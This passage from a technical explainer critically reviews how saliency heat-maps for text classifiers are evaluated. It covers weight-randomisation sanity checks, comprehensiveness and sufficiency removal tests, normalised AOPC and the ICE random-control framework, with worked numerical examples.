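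Saliency scores can be evidence of what a model relies on only if they depend on what it has learned. Adebayo and colleagues proposed two ways to check whether the scores change when the model does.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

The first check replaces the trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output and continuing until no learned weights remain. After each replacement, it recomputes the saliency map for the same input and measures how similar the new map is to the trained network's map. A variant randomises a single layer and leaves the others intact.

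In the second check, researchers shuffle the labels of the training data, train a new network of the same design on them, and compare its maps with those of the normally trained network. Adebayo and colleagues trained the new network until its accuracy on the training data exceeded 95%. Nothing in the pictures predicts the shuffled labels, so a network can only reach that accuracy by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new pictures. If the two networks' maps look alike, the maps can't explain anything about how the inputs relate to the true labels.

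Adebayo and colleagues ran the first check in 17 stages on Inception v3, a large network trained on photographs. They ran both checks on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on pictures of clothing. They compared maps using the rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. They calculated it once with signed scores and once with absolute values. For the photographs, they also used two measures of visual similarity, including the structural similarity index, which compares two pictures patch by patch.

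The plain gradient passed both checks, as did GradCAM, which uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer. Guided BackProp, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, failed, and so did its combination with GradCAM. In one example, a network estimated children's ages from X-rays of their bones, and its Guided BackProp map looked virtually the same after random numbers replaced every weight.

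The results for integrated gradients and gradient × input depended on whether the maps kept the signs of the scores. With absolute values, the maps stayed highly correlated with the originals, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Shuffling the labels similarly changed many signs but left the shape of the digit visible. Later papers often simplify these findings. For example, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, write that Adebayo and colleagues found most gradient-based methods invariant to both checks, although the plain gradient had passed them.

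The outline survives because, for images, gradient × input multiplies each pixel's value by its slope and keeps the products separate. A black pixel has the value 0, so it scores 0 whatever the slope is.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, replied to an earlier version of the paper and argued that integrated gradients appeared to fail because of how the paper measured similarity. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, and with a black reference input they all score zero in every network. Two sets of random positive numbers have a rank correlation above 0.8 if they share zeros in half of their positions. When they left out the black pixels, the correlation of the absolute scores fell to about 0.4. They got almost the same figure, 0.42, by multiplying one image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image alone.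 They stressed that none of this shows that integrated gradients can be trusted.

Text can produce the same artefact. If software pads a 200-word film review to 512 positions and also uses padding as the reference input, 312 positions score zero for every model. Including those positions in a rank correlation makes any two maps appear to agree strongly.

### Why text differs from images

For text, gradient × input and integrated gradients normally score a word by adding up the products over all the numbers in its embedding. Suppose that randomising the weights turns a word's slopes into independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Its gradient × input score then has mean 0 and a standard deviation of s times the L2 norm of its embedding. The embedding's length therefore sets the typical size of the score, and the sign is random. For the earlier word with the embedding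 (2, −1), a random gradient of (0.3, −0.4) gives a score of 1.0, and another of (−0.2, 0.5) gives −0.9. If the words of a text have embeddings of similar length, nothing comparable to the bird's outline is left. Some of the pattern may survive if the lengths differ a lot and the reader looks only at the strength of the colours.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues tested this on a BERT model that they had fine-tuned (trained further) on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They computed integrated gradients with and without the usual final multiplication by the distance from the reference input. Leaving out this multiplication roughly halved the structural similarity between the original and randomised maps for images, but made little difference for text. Once the text model's top layer was random, the median cosine similarity to the original scores was close to zero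 for both versions, where 1 would mean the same pattern of scores and 0 an unrelated one. Retraining on shuffled labels also produced clearly different maps.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues' explanation is that positive and negative products cancel in the sum, and that embeddings lack the strong spatial patterns of an image. This seems right, but their evidence is thin. Their main result for text comes from one short sentence, with ten random draws for each layer, and they then repeated the measurement on ten sentences. Similarity varies a good deal by chance when a sentence has only a few words, and their rank correlations varied more for text than for images. The experiment makes it plausible that integrated gradients respond to the weights of a text model. It provides little evidence about texts of several thousand words, and it didn't include the gradient norm, which has no signs to cancel.

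### The gradient norm and the top of the network

*On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers* (Zafar, Donini and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study that did include the norm. It tested BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each on four tasks, giving 16 combinations of model and task. Three of the tasks were to classify the sentiment of financial headlines, film-review sentences and whole film reviews, and the fourth was to predict a person's profession from a short biography. Each classifier consisted of a pretrained encoder, which turns the text into a summary vector, and a small two-layer "head", which turns that vector into a prediction.

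For each combination, they trained two models whose heads started from different random weights. They also replaced the first model's head with an untrained one. They then compared which words were in the top quarter of the scores, dividing the number of words in both top quarters by the number in at least one. Two random selections would overlap by about 14% on this measure. The table shows averages over the 16 combinations.

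| Score | Two trained models | Trained model and same model with random head |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 68% | 69% |
| SmoothGrad (gradient averaged over noisy copies of the input) | 67% | 64% |
| Integrated gradients | 56% | 50% |
| KernelSHAP | 65% | 29% |

An overlap of 68% means that the two models share about 20 of the 25 highlighted words in a text of 100 words. A trained model therefore resembles a model with a random head as closely as it resembles another trained model, as measured by the gradient norm. The figures for integrated gradients are not comparable with those of Kokhlikyan and colleagues, because Zafar and colleagues reduced each word's values to one number by taking the L2 norm. This kept positive and negative values from cancelling, but the scores lost both their signs and their completeness.

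A toy model shows how the norm can ignore the head. Suppose the encoder's summary of a two-word text is 3x₁ + 0.3x₂, where x₁ is the embedding of "detained" and x₂ that of "Tuesday", and the head multiplies this summary by a weight vector w. The logit and its gradients are

$$f = w\cdot(3x_1+0.3x_2),\qquad g_1 = 3w,\qquad g_2 = 0.3w .$$

The gradient norm for "detained" is ten times the norm for "Tuesday", whatever w is. Let x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0, 1). With w = (1, 0), replacing "detained" with zeros lowers the logit by 3, and replacing "Tuesday" does nothing. With w = (0, 1), replacing "detained" does nothing, and replacing "Tuesday" lowers the logit by 0.3. The two models use different words but have identical gradient norms. Gradient × input gives (3, 0) for the first model and (0, 0.3) for the second, which matches the drops in the logit in both cases.

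Real encoders are more complicated, but a word that hardly affects the summary will tend to have a small norm under any head. KernelSHAP, which doesn't use gradients, adds some support. It estimates a word's contribution from the model's outputs on many copies of the text with different words replaced, and its overlap dropped from 65% to 29% when the head was random. So the random head had changed how the output responds to words, and the norm barely reflected the change. But part of the difference between the methods may come from KernelSHAP's scores being signed, since a word that switches from supporting the prediction to opposing it will leave KernelSHAP's top quarter but can stay in the norm's.

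The models that Zafar and colleagues call untrained were also partly trained. Their encoders kept everything they had learned in pretraining, and possibly more, because training could also adjust the encoder's last two layers. On the film-review sentences, which divide almost evenly between positive and negative, BERT with a random head was right only 21% of the time. Reversing its answers would make it right 79% of the time, so the model still separated the two classes but had the labels swapped. It may well use much the same words as the trained model, in which case similar norms would be correct. The comparison also covers only texts on which both models predict the same class, which given the two accuracies can't be more than 34% of the sentences. Randomising the encoder as well would have been a cleaner test, and Zafar and colleagues suggest it for future work.

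They count it as a further failure that the scores still beat random scores on these models at finding words whose removal changes the label. That doesn't follow, because a network with random weights is still a function of its input, and a faithful score should describe that function too.

### Stability across training runs

The column for two trained models raises the separate question of whether models that behave alike get similar scores. The two models gave the same label to between 88% and 98% of the test texts, and Zafar and colleagues treat them as almost functionally equivalent. Yet their scores could differ. Both models labelled one sentence about a skilfully made suspense film as positive, but the top words by gradient norm included "substance", "coloring" and "movie" for one model and "heart" and "suspense" for the other. Only "at" and "yarn" were on both lists.

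Both maps may be right, even though they differ. A true gradient depends only on the function that the network computes, so if the gradients differ, the functions differ somewhere near this text, even if the labels agree. (Logit gradients may also differ because of a shared term that cancels out of the probabilities, as in the previous section.) For example, one classifier of human-rights cases might rely on "detained" and another on "custody", and the two might still agree on every real case because the words nearly always occur together. Zafar and colleagues mention this kind of redundancy as a possible cause of the differing maps.

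The instability does limit what a map can show beyond one trained model. A researcher who trains a single classifier and publishes its top words as the features that predict a violation might get a noticeably different list from another training run. Both models in Zafar and colleagues' study started from the same pretrained encoder, whereas *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) compared classifiers built on ten BERT models pretrained from different random starting weights. Gradient-based scores agreed less between these models than did scores from the paper's own method, which tracks how the layers mix information from different words.

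Scoring larger units can make the scores more consistent. *More Than Words* (2021) compared whole sentences instead of single words. In one experiment with BERT, SHAP scores and film reviews, the top quarter of sentences was identical for both trained models in 53% of cases. Full agreement is easier to reach with sentences than with words, because a review of a dozen sentences has only three in its top quarter. On one of the paper's other datasets, the scores were more consistent for single words than for sentences.

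But higher agreement between training runs isn't always better. A program that colours rare words would give the same scores for every run because it ignores the model, and it would fail the randomisation check for the same reason. Pure noise would pass that check but show no agreement between runs. A score therefore has to do reasonably well on both comparisons before either result counts in its favour.

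### When a good score stays the same

The randomisation check works only if an accurate map must change when the weights are randomised. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that whether it must change depends on the task. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a trained network has to use it and a random network has nothing else to respond to. A perfect method could therefore highlight the same pixels for both.

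Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the picture. In one task, a photograph from one group of classes, such as an espresso, appears next to a photograph from another group, such as a baboon, and only the first group determines the label. The trained network's maps concentrated on the espresso, while a random network's maps covered both photographs. This was true for both the plain gradient and Guided BackProp, which had failed the original check but now passed. They conclude that the check may be too weak to tell methods apart.

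Their evidence is mostly example pictures, with no measure of similarity. It also doesn't show that Guided BackProp is reliable for ordinary photographs. If its map of a bird looks the same with random weights, the map is no evidence of what the network learned about birds, even if the method does well on espressos and baboons. A pass or failure applies only to the method on the task tested. For text, too, a result for six-word film reviews may not hold for the facts of a court case.

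Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) make a second criticism in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*. They found that the weight-randomisation check ranked methods in nearly the opposite order to a test that blurred the highest-scoring patches of a photograph and measured the effect on the prediction. Guided BackProp did much better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients on the blurring test, but much worse on the randomisation check.

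They trace part of this gap to the similarity measure. The structural similarity index contains the covariance of the two maps, which is zero on average when one of them is unrelated noise, so noise gets almost the best possible result. Gradients in deep networks are often noisy, so they do well on the test partly for a reason unrelated to accuracy. Rank correlation and cosine similarity have the same weakness, because they also fall to zero for unrelated noise. The near-zero values that Kokhlikyan and colleagues report for text could therefore mean that the scores depend strongly on the weights, or that gradients in a partly random BERT are mostly noise.

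Binder and colleagues attribute the rest of the gap to randomising from the top layer down. If the lower layers don't respond to some part of the input, no set of weights above them can make the network respond to it, so an accurate method will give that part a low score both before and after randomisation. Strong signals in the lower layers also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues calculate how often random weights would let a weakly active group of units raise the next unit's input by more than a strongly active group does. If the groups are equally large and every unit in the strong group is at least ten times as active as those in the weak group, this happens in at most about 3% of the cases where the strong group raises that input.

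Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, preserve even more of a model's original behaviour when a layer is randomised. When Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in a network with skip connections, the logits remained clearly correlated with the original ones. Because the model's behaviour had changed only partly, its saliency map should have done the same. BERT has skip connections in every layer, and the encoder that Zafar and colleagues left intact is an extreme case of unchanged lower layers.

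Binder and colleagues still agree that changing a model's parameters should change the explanation. They recommend testing only whether randomising the parameters changes the explanation, not using the size of the change to rank the methods that pass.

### Repaired tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the check with two versions in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Both avoid the original check's top-down order.

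Smooth MPRT (for "model parameter randomisation test") reduces the advantage of noisy methods. It averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of each input before comparing the trained network with the randomised one. Averaging made the gradient methods' maps from the two networks more similar, which means that noise had been improving these methods' results. But the differences between methods shrank only a little, with the largest gap in structural similarity falling from about 0.38 to 0.34 in one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 in another.

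Efficient MPRT does without a comparison of the two maps. It sorts the scores of each map into bins and calculates the entropy ξ of the result, which is low if most scores fall into a few bins and high if they spread evenly. The test result is the relative increase once the whole network is random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}.$$

Suppose a trained model gives 95 words a score near zero and 5 words the same high score, so the scores fill two bins. The entropy is about 0.20. If the random model's scores spread evenly over ten bins, the entropy rises to 2.30 and the result is about 10.6. The idea is that a model that has learned nothing should produce a map with no clear focus. However, the entropy depends only on how many scores fall into each bin, so the result would be the same if a method assigned all the right values to the wrong words.

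Hedström and colleagues applied the new tests to ten methods on image classifiers. Every method, including Guided BackProp, changed somewhat after randomisation and so passed the yes-or-no version of the check. No method was consistently best, and the entropy test ranked Guided BackProp above the gradient methods, reversing the original ranking. In some settings, random scores ranked above real methods by small margins. Hedström and colleagues also measured the reliability of the tests themselves on a scale from 0 to 1. The entropy test was more reliable than the original in 12 of 16 comparisons, but its reliability ranged from 0.55 to 0.74. Applying it to a text classifier would be harder still, because 20 words make a very rough histogram.

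### How little a pass proves

Two invented scores pass the randomisation check but are useless. The first comes from a random-number generator seeded with the model's weights. Changing a single weight gives an entirely new map, which is the best possible result on the check. The second gives each word the exact effect of deleting the word after it. These scores depend on what the model has learned and would change completely with random weights, but in "police detained the applicant", "police" gets the score that "detained" should have.

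Real scores can have the same defect. In the saturated model from the previous section, with the logit 4·min(1, x₁) + x₂, the gradient at x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1 is zero for the first word, although zeroing that word has the larger effect. If someone changes the second word's weight from 1 to −3, its gradient also changes to −3. The gradient correctly reflects the new weight, but the first word's score is still incorrectly zero. Developers can also train a model to have misleading gradients, and Zafar and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers deliberately produced misleading scores.

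Failing the randomisation test is more informative than passing it, provided that randomisation really changed the model's behaviour on the text. Suppose a court classifier with a random head predicts something quite different about a case, but the heat-map still highlights "detained" most strongly. The highlight then can't show what the classifier learned about detention in training. If the highlight disappears, it did depend on training, but the word may still have no effect on the prediction. Testing this requires changing the text, for instance by removing the word, and running the trained model again.

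## Does the prediction change when the highlighted words are removed?

Researchers usually test a heat-map by removing the words it highlights, running the same trained model again and measuring how far the probability of the predicted class falls. Enguehard compared versions of integrated gradients this way, as did Sanyal and Ren. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) defined the two measurements that have become standard. It is a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the passages that support each answer. A rationale's agreement with those passages measures its plausibility, and DeYoung and colleagues added the removal measurements to test whether the rationale had influenced the model's output.

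### Two measurements and a control

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full text x, r the rationale, and x∖r the text without the rationale. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r).$$

A rationale does well if removing it lowers the probability of the model's original prediction a lot (high comprehensiveness) and keeping only the rationale lowers it just a little (low sufficiency). Some papers reverse the sufficiency scale so that higher is better. Either score can be negative, which means the model became more confident after words were removed.

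Deleting a fifth of any text does some damage, so comprehensiveness should be compared with the result of deleting random words. Suppose a court classifier gives a violation a probability of 0.90. Deleting the highest-scoring fifth of the words lowers this to 0.55, and keeping only that fifth gives 0.80. Comprehensiveness is then 0.35 and sufficiency 0.10, which both look good without a baseline. If deleting a random fifth leaves a probability of 0.60 on average, random deletion has a comprehensiveness of 0.30, and the saliency scores beat chance by only 0.05.

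Whether 0.05 is a large difference depends on how much the controls vary. If removing fifty random sets of words leaves probabilities between 0.58 and 0.62, none of them lowers the probability as much as removing the rationale does. If the probabilities range from 0.45 to 0.75, perhaps a third of the sets lower it more, and the rationale's effect is not unusual. Sufficiency also needs a comparison, because a classifier that gives an empty text a probability of 0.80 would produce a sufficiency of 0.10 for a rationale with no words in it.

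Random controls are also fairly easy to beat. A random fifth of an account consists largely of words like "the" and "of", so a program that highlights the rarest words would probably beat it without using the model. Beating the controls shows that the chosen words matter to the prediction, but not that the gradient contributed more than a preference for content words. A stricter control would draw random words of the same kinds, with as many nouns and verbs as the rationale contains.

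A cut-off of one fifth is arbitrary, so DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and average the falls in probability. This average is usually called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For example, falls of 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.50 would give an AOPC of 0.26. The table gives their results for simple gradients and for random scores, with the random results averaged over ten runs.

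| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, gradient | Comprehensiveness, random | Sufficiency, gradient | Sufficiency, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.142 | 0.058 | 0.112 | 0.330 |
| Fact-checking (FEVER) | 0.059 | 0.034 | 0.136 | 0.122 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 0.077 | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions (CoS-E) | 0.124 | 0.072 | 0.226 | 0.224 |
| Sentence pairs (e-SNLI) | 0.180 | 0.081 | 0.472 | 0.487 |
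| Clinical trials (Evidence Inference) | 0.046 | −0.001 | −0.138 | −0.026 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.031 | 0.005 |

Gradient scores had higher comprehensiveness than random scores on all seven datasets, but better sufficiency on only four. The clearest success was on film reviews, where the predicted probability fell by 33 points when only random words were kept and by 11 points when only the highest-scoring words were kept. On fact-checking, comprehensiveness was 2.5 points higher than with random scores, and sufficiency was slightly worse. DeYoung and colleagues did not test whether such small differences could be due to chance.

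LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the outputs on many copies of a text with words missing, beat gradients on comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets, scoring 0.437 against 0.180 on sentence pairs. This is expected, because LIME is fitted to the effects of removing words and the test measures those same effects. Some critics therefore say that such tests measure how closely one method resembles another. But if the question is what happens when certain words are removed, LIME has a legitimate advantage, because it uses the results of actual removals while gradient methods extrapolate from a slope.

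### Confident on a single word

Removing the lowest-scoring words should leave the core of the text. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tried this with gradient × input in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*. They removed the lowest-scoring word, recomputed the scores, and repeated this for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They also tried several low-scoring candidates at each step to find the shortest possible remainder. The tasks were answering a question about a paragraph, judging how a second sentence relates to a first, and answering a question about a picture. The researchers removed words only from the question or the second sentence.

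The remaining text averaged 2.3 words for questions about paragraphs, 1.5 for sentence pairs and 2.3 for questions about pictures. Given a paragraph about the inventor Nikola Tesla, one model correctly answered the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" with a confidence of 0.78. It gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.91 when the question was just "did". If we treat those confidences as probabilities, the rationale "did" has a sufficiency of −0.13, which is better than the score of 0 that the full question would get.

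Using 200 correctly answered examples per task, Feng and colleagues found that when people saw only such fragments, their scores fell from 81 to 32 for questions about paragraphs and from 76 to 41 for questions about pictures. When people compared each fragment with an equally short random selection from the same text, they chose the two about equally often for most tasks.

The gradients may still have been right. One paragraph given to the model said that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. In the question "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the lowest-scoring word was "Broncos". Removing it makes the question unanswerable, but the model still chose Stanford, about as confidently as before. The low score was therefore correct, and Feng and colleagues blame the model, which had not learned to be less confident when a question lacks a crucial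 word.

That seems right for the first deletion, which leaves something close to a real question. It's less clear what the output means once only "did" remains, because the training data presumably contained no such questions. Feng and colleagues' own remedy shows that ordinary training does little to determine how models behave on fragments. They trained the models further, rewarding uncertainty on the shortened texts. Accuracy on normal examples changed by less than a percentage point, but the shortened versions of questions about paragraphs grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. Although the extra training may also have changed what the models rely on in full questions, equally accurate models can clearly differ in how they respond to fragments, and a sufficiency test with a small rationale depends almost entirely on those responses.

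A word's importance can also change as other words are deleted. In a question about a company that won a free advertisement, "advertisement" was the most important word by its one-word removal effect. After "QuickBooks" was removed, "advertisement" became the least important. A ranking computed on the full text may therefore be out of date after the first few deletions, but the standard test uses that one ranking up to 50% deletion.

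### Masks, gaps and zeros

Critics of removal tests often object that the altered text is out-of-distribution, so a fall in probability might come from the loss of information or merely from the strangeness of the text. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) finds this argument too weak because, for a single trained model, replacing the words is unambiguously what changed the output.

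Their own objection is that people take a heat-map to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on inputs unlike anything in that data, the output depends heavily on accidents such as the random starting weights. Their hypothetical example is a BERT model trained to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary. Masking the only word leaves a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in that training.

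Suppose this model happens to give the mask token a 90% probability of being positive, and gives "excellent" 95% and "dreadful" 5%. Masking "excellent" lowers the probability by only 5 points, while masking "dreadful" raises it by 85. Another training run might produce a model that classifies every dictionary word identically but gives the mask token 10%, and then masking "excellent" would have the larger effect.

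Both measurements are correct, and each model does rely on one of the words under this particular change. But it is a mistake to treat the result as information about sentiment. People who ask whether a classifier relies on "detained" rarely want to know how it responds to a mask token.

Hase and colleagues also compared five ways to remove words: deleting them, replacing them with a mask token, setting their embeddings to zero, blocking the network's attention to them, and averaging the predictions over substitutes from a language model. They removed the same random 20%, 50% or 80% of the words each way and measured accuracy, using BERT and RoBERTa models from ten training runs each. Masking and blocking attention reduced accuracy the least. With BERT on film-review sentences, zero embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.5 points more than masking. With RoBERTa, deletion lowered it by up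 to 4.7 points more than blocking attention.

They read a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign that the altered text is less unusual for the model. This is reasonable for masks, gaps and zeros, which convey the same lack of information. It is less convincing for substitutes proposed by a language model, which were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operator. The language model may well fill the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" where the critic wrote "gorgeous". The result is normal English, but the classifier would be right to change its answer.

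Their comparison of explanation methods shows that integrated gradients can miss sets of words whose removal changes the prediction far more than removing the words it highlights. They drew many random word sets for each text and kept the one that scored best, rather than averaging the scores. Each method could run the model about 1,000 times per text. On sentence pairs, the best random set had a comprehensiveness of 87 points, against 34 for integrated gradients with a mask-token reference input. On fact-checking, the figures were 32 and 18.

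However, a set of words can win such a search without explaining the model, because the search will also find fragments like "did" if they happen to push the probability to an extreme. When Hase and colleagues trained their models on texts with missing words as well as on full texts, the comprehensiveness of the best random sets fell by up to 24 points. The high scores had apparently depended partly on the models' unfamiliarity with texts with missing words. This remedy is related to the retraining methods in the next section.

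### A perfect explanation can score 0.75 or 0.90

Removal scores also depend on how the model combines its inputs, even when the explanation is flawless. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models of four inputs, all set to 1:

$$f_1 = 0.2x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3 + 0.4x_4, \qquad f_2 = 0.1x_2 + 0.7x_3 + 0.2x_4.$$

Both models output 1, and because they are linear, the weights are the exact contributions of the inputs. Removing f₁'s inputs one by one, from the largest weight to the smallest, lowers its output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For f₂, the totals are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. f₂ has a higher comprehensiveness score only because its weight is concentrated on one input.

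Combinations of inputs have an even stronger effect. The table gives the lowest and highest average drops that any order of removal can produce. The third model needs only one input from each pair, while the fourth needs both.

| Model | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| f₁, weight spread over the inputs | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| f₂, weight concentrated on one input | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄) | 0.325 | 0.60 |
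| 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄) | 0.65 | 0.925 |

The worst possible ranking for the "and" model scores 0.65, while the best possible ranking for the "or" model scores 0.60, so anyone comparing the raw scores would prefer the wrong explanation. A classifier would behave more like the "or" model if the case description it reads states the central facts several times.

Edin and colleagues found similar differences in real models. On short business reviews, they tried every order in which the words could be removed. The highest possible score averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model and 0.8 for a BERT model, which they had obtained ready-trained from different collections of reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore close to the maximum for one model and poor for the other. They propose to rescale each score by the limits for the same model and text:

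$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}.$$

If the lowest possible score is 0.05 for both models, a score of 0.25 normalizes to 0.80 for a model whose maximum is 0.30 and to 0.27 for a model whose maximum is 0.80.

Trying every order of removing the words is feasible only for very short texts, because ten words have 3.6 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that keeps only the most promising partial orders, usually five at a time. The search took about ten minutes per text at BERT's maximum length of 512 tokens, on one data-centre GPU. For models trained on news topics, it had to keep 1,000 orders.

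Normalising often changed which model scored higher, but mostly preserved the order of explanation methods within one model. The rank correlation between raw and normalised comprehensiveness was between 0.81 and 0.99 for methods, but only 0.25 for models on news topics. So a study that compares gradient × input with integrated gradients on one classifier can usually skip the correction, but a claim that one classifier is easier to explain than another needs it. Edin and colleagues list eleven studies at leading conferences that compared raw scores across models. Comparing raw scores between texts also calls for caution, because the limits vary from text to text.

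Normalising the score doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar inputs. The search for the limits also uses masked texts, and the removal order that scores highest may do so because the model behaves erratically on some fragments. A normalised score measures how close an explanation comes to the best result possible with the removal operator used.

### Fifty random controls and two operators

Basu and Chakraborty (2026) combine random controls with a comparison of removal operators in *ICE*, a preprint from March 2026. They study seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks: the sentiment of film-review sentences, the sentiment of whole reviews, the relation between two sentences, and the topic of news items. They test gradient scores and attention scores on 500 texts per task. Attention scores record how strongly the network weights each token when it combines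 information.

For each text, they kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and altered the rest, so this is a test of sufficiency. One operator deletes the other tokens. The other replaces them with tokens drawn from different texts, after filtering out words that give away a label. The result for each rationale is the share of the original signal that survives:

$$\frac{p(\text{altered text}) - p(\text{empty text})}{p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{empty text})}.$$

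In the court classifier example, when the score falls from 0.90 to 0.80, the rationale preserves 75% of the signal if an empty text scores 0.50, but only 17% if an empty text scores 0.78. Basu and Chakraborty then test 50 random sets of the same size in the same way. The win rate is the percentage of these sets that the rationale beats, so 50% means no better than chance. They classify a win rate above 60% as faithful and one below 50% as "anti-faithful".

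The table gives the win rates of gradient scores under deletion, in per cent.

| Model | Film reviews | Film sentences | News topics | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.4 | 55.4 | 55.1 | 53.9 |
| Mistral | 78.4 | 47.4 | 60.7 | 50.7 |
| DeepSeek | 70.2 | 40.5 | 39.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 68.6 | 42.4 | 44.2 | 83.7 |
| LFM2 | 54.0 | 41.8 | 49.6 | 45.3 |
| Llama 3.1 | 47.4 | 46.0 | 42.2 | 97.2 |
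| GPT-2 | 42.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 | 29.5 |

Gradient scores did worse than random in 14 of these 28 settings, and attention scores did worse in 4. Most of the gradient failures were on film sentences and news topics. Basu and Chakraborty report that gradient scores are often high for function words at the start of a sentence. For a text containing "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the highest-scoring word was "a", which did no better than any of the random sets.

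However, nine of the 18 figures lie between 45% and 50%. The preprint gives confidence intervals for a few individual win rates, and these extend up to 5.5 points either way, so about half of the "anti-faithful" settings may be at chance level. Chance level would still be a poor result for a method that should pick out the important words. But the same kind of score reached 97.2% with Llama 3.1 on sentence pairs and 91.4% with Qwen on film reviews, so a single verdict on gradients would be wrong for a good part of the table.

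The choice of removal operator had its largest effect on an attention score. With Llama 3.2 on sentence pairs, attention had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion and 42.6% under replacement. The win rate for gradient scores in the same setting hardly changed, from 83.7% to 83.4%, and with Llama 3.1 it fell from 97.2% to 90.1%. Switching operators moved 5 of the 28 attention results across a 55% threshold for positive evidence, three of them by less than 9 points. Basu and Chakraborty give no such count for gradients, so their main finding about operators applies mainly to attention.

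In a smaller experiment with GPT-2 and 100 film sentences, the win rate for gradients varied widely with how the other words were removed. It was 52.8% when they were deleted, 22.0% when they were replaced with an "unknown word" token, and 21.6% when they were replaced with padding. Basu and Chakraborty attribute this to degenerate outputs, because GPT-2 never learned to treat such tokens as gaps. But the random sets were masked the same way, so unfamiliar tokens alone should leave the win rate near 50%. Ties may explain part of the drop, because they count as losses. If masking makes the model return nearly the same output whatever words remain, a rationale will win less than half the time even if it's no worse than the random sets.

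Replacing the removed words can also affect the result. Keeping "gorgeous" and "seductive" and filling the gaps with words from other texts can produce "gorgeous a seductive an", which does not read like a real review. The filter for label words contained no topic words for the news items, so the replacements could add evidence for another topic. In a check of 490 texts, 3.7% contained leftover label words, and the effect on win rates was not statistically significant.

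### Checking the ICE results

Basu and Chakraborty also compared win rates with the overlap between the highlighted words and the words people had marked. The correlation was below 0.04 in absolute value for every combination they tried, which suggests that plausibility does not predict faithfulness. They tested three models on sentence pairs, with 351 to 493 texts each, and acknowledge that they could have missed a correlation below about 0.14. GPT-2's accuracy on that task was between 31% and 34% depending on the prompt, about what guessing among three answers would achieve. There is little reason to expect the words people marked in support of the right answer to match the words behind a guess.

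The wording of the prompt also changed the results for explanations. On sentence pairs, GPT-2's gradient scores had a win rate of 14.7% with one prompt, which is worse than random, and 68.6% with another, which is clearly better.

Some of the preprint's tables disagree. For GPT-2 on French reviews, using the top 20% of tokens, one table lists a win rate of 15.8% for attention and another lists 49.0%. The gradient win rates for the same setting are 14.8% and 49.6%. French is one of the preprint's main examples of explanations that are much worse than random, but the higher figures would put them at about chance level. For English, a recount from the published win rates gives the same totals as the preprint, 18 of 56 settings and 5 of 28 changes of verdict.

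The preprint includes results for BERT, which is closer to the usual text classifier than the larger models are. Basu and Chakraborty count the texts on which a rationale beats 100 random sets by a statistically significant margin. Gradient rationales did so on 57% of whole film reviews and on none of the texts in four other datasets. Integrated-gradients rationales did so on none of the texts in any of the five datasets. With 100 controls, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for testing 500 texts at once works as the preprint describes, about 50 texts must reach that value for any to count as significant. The count could therefore be zero even if the rationale beat every control on dozens of texts.

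Basu and Chakraborty overstate their novelty when they write that no earlier framework compared rationales with random sets of the same size, because DeYoung and colleagues published random scores next to their own in 2019. ICE does add a test on each text, which an average over ten runs can't replace. Without such a test, a high raw score can mislead. In a separate ICE experiment that removed sentences from a model's written reasoning, one model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95, but its rationales beat only 19% of the random selections because removing almost anything destroyed the answer.

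### Good and bad results on a single case

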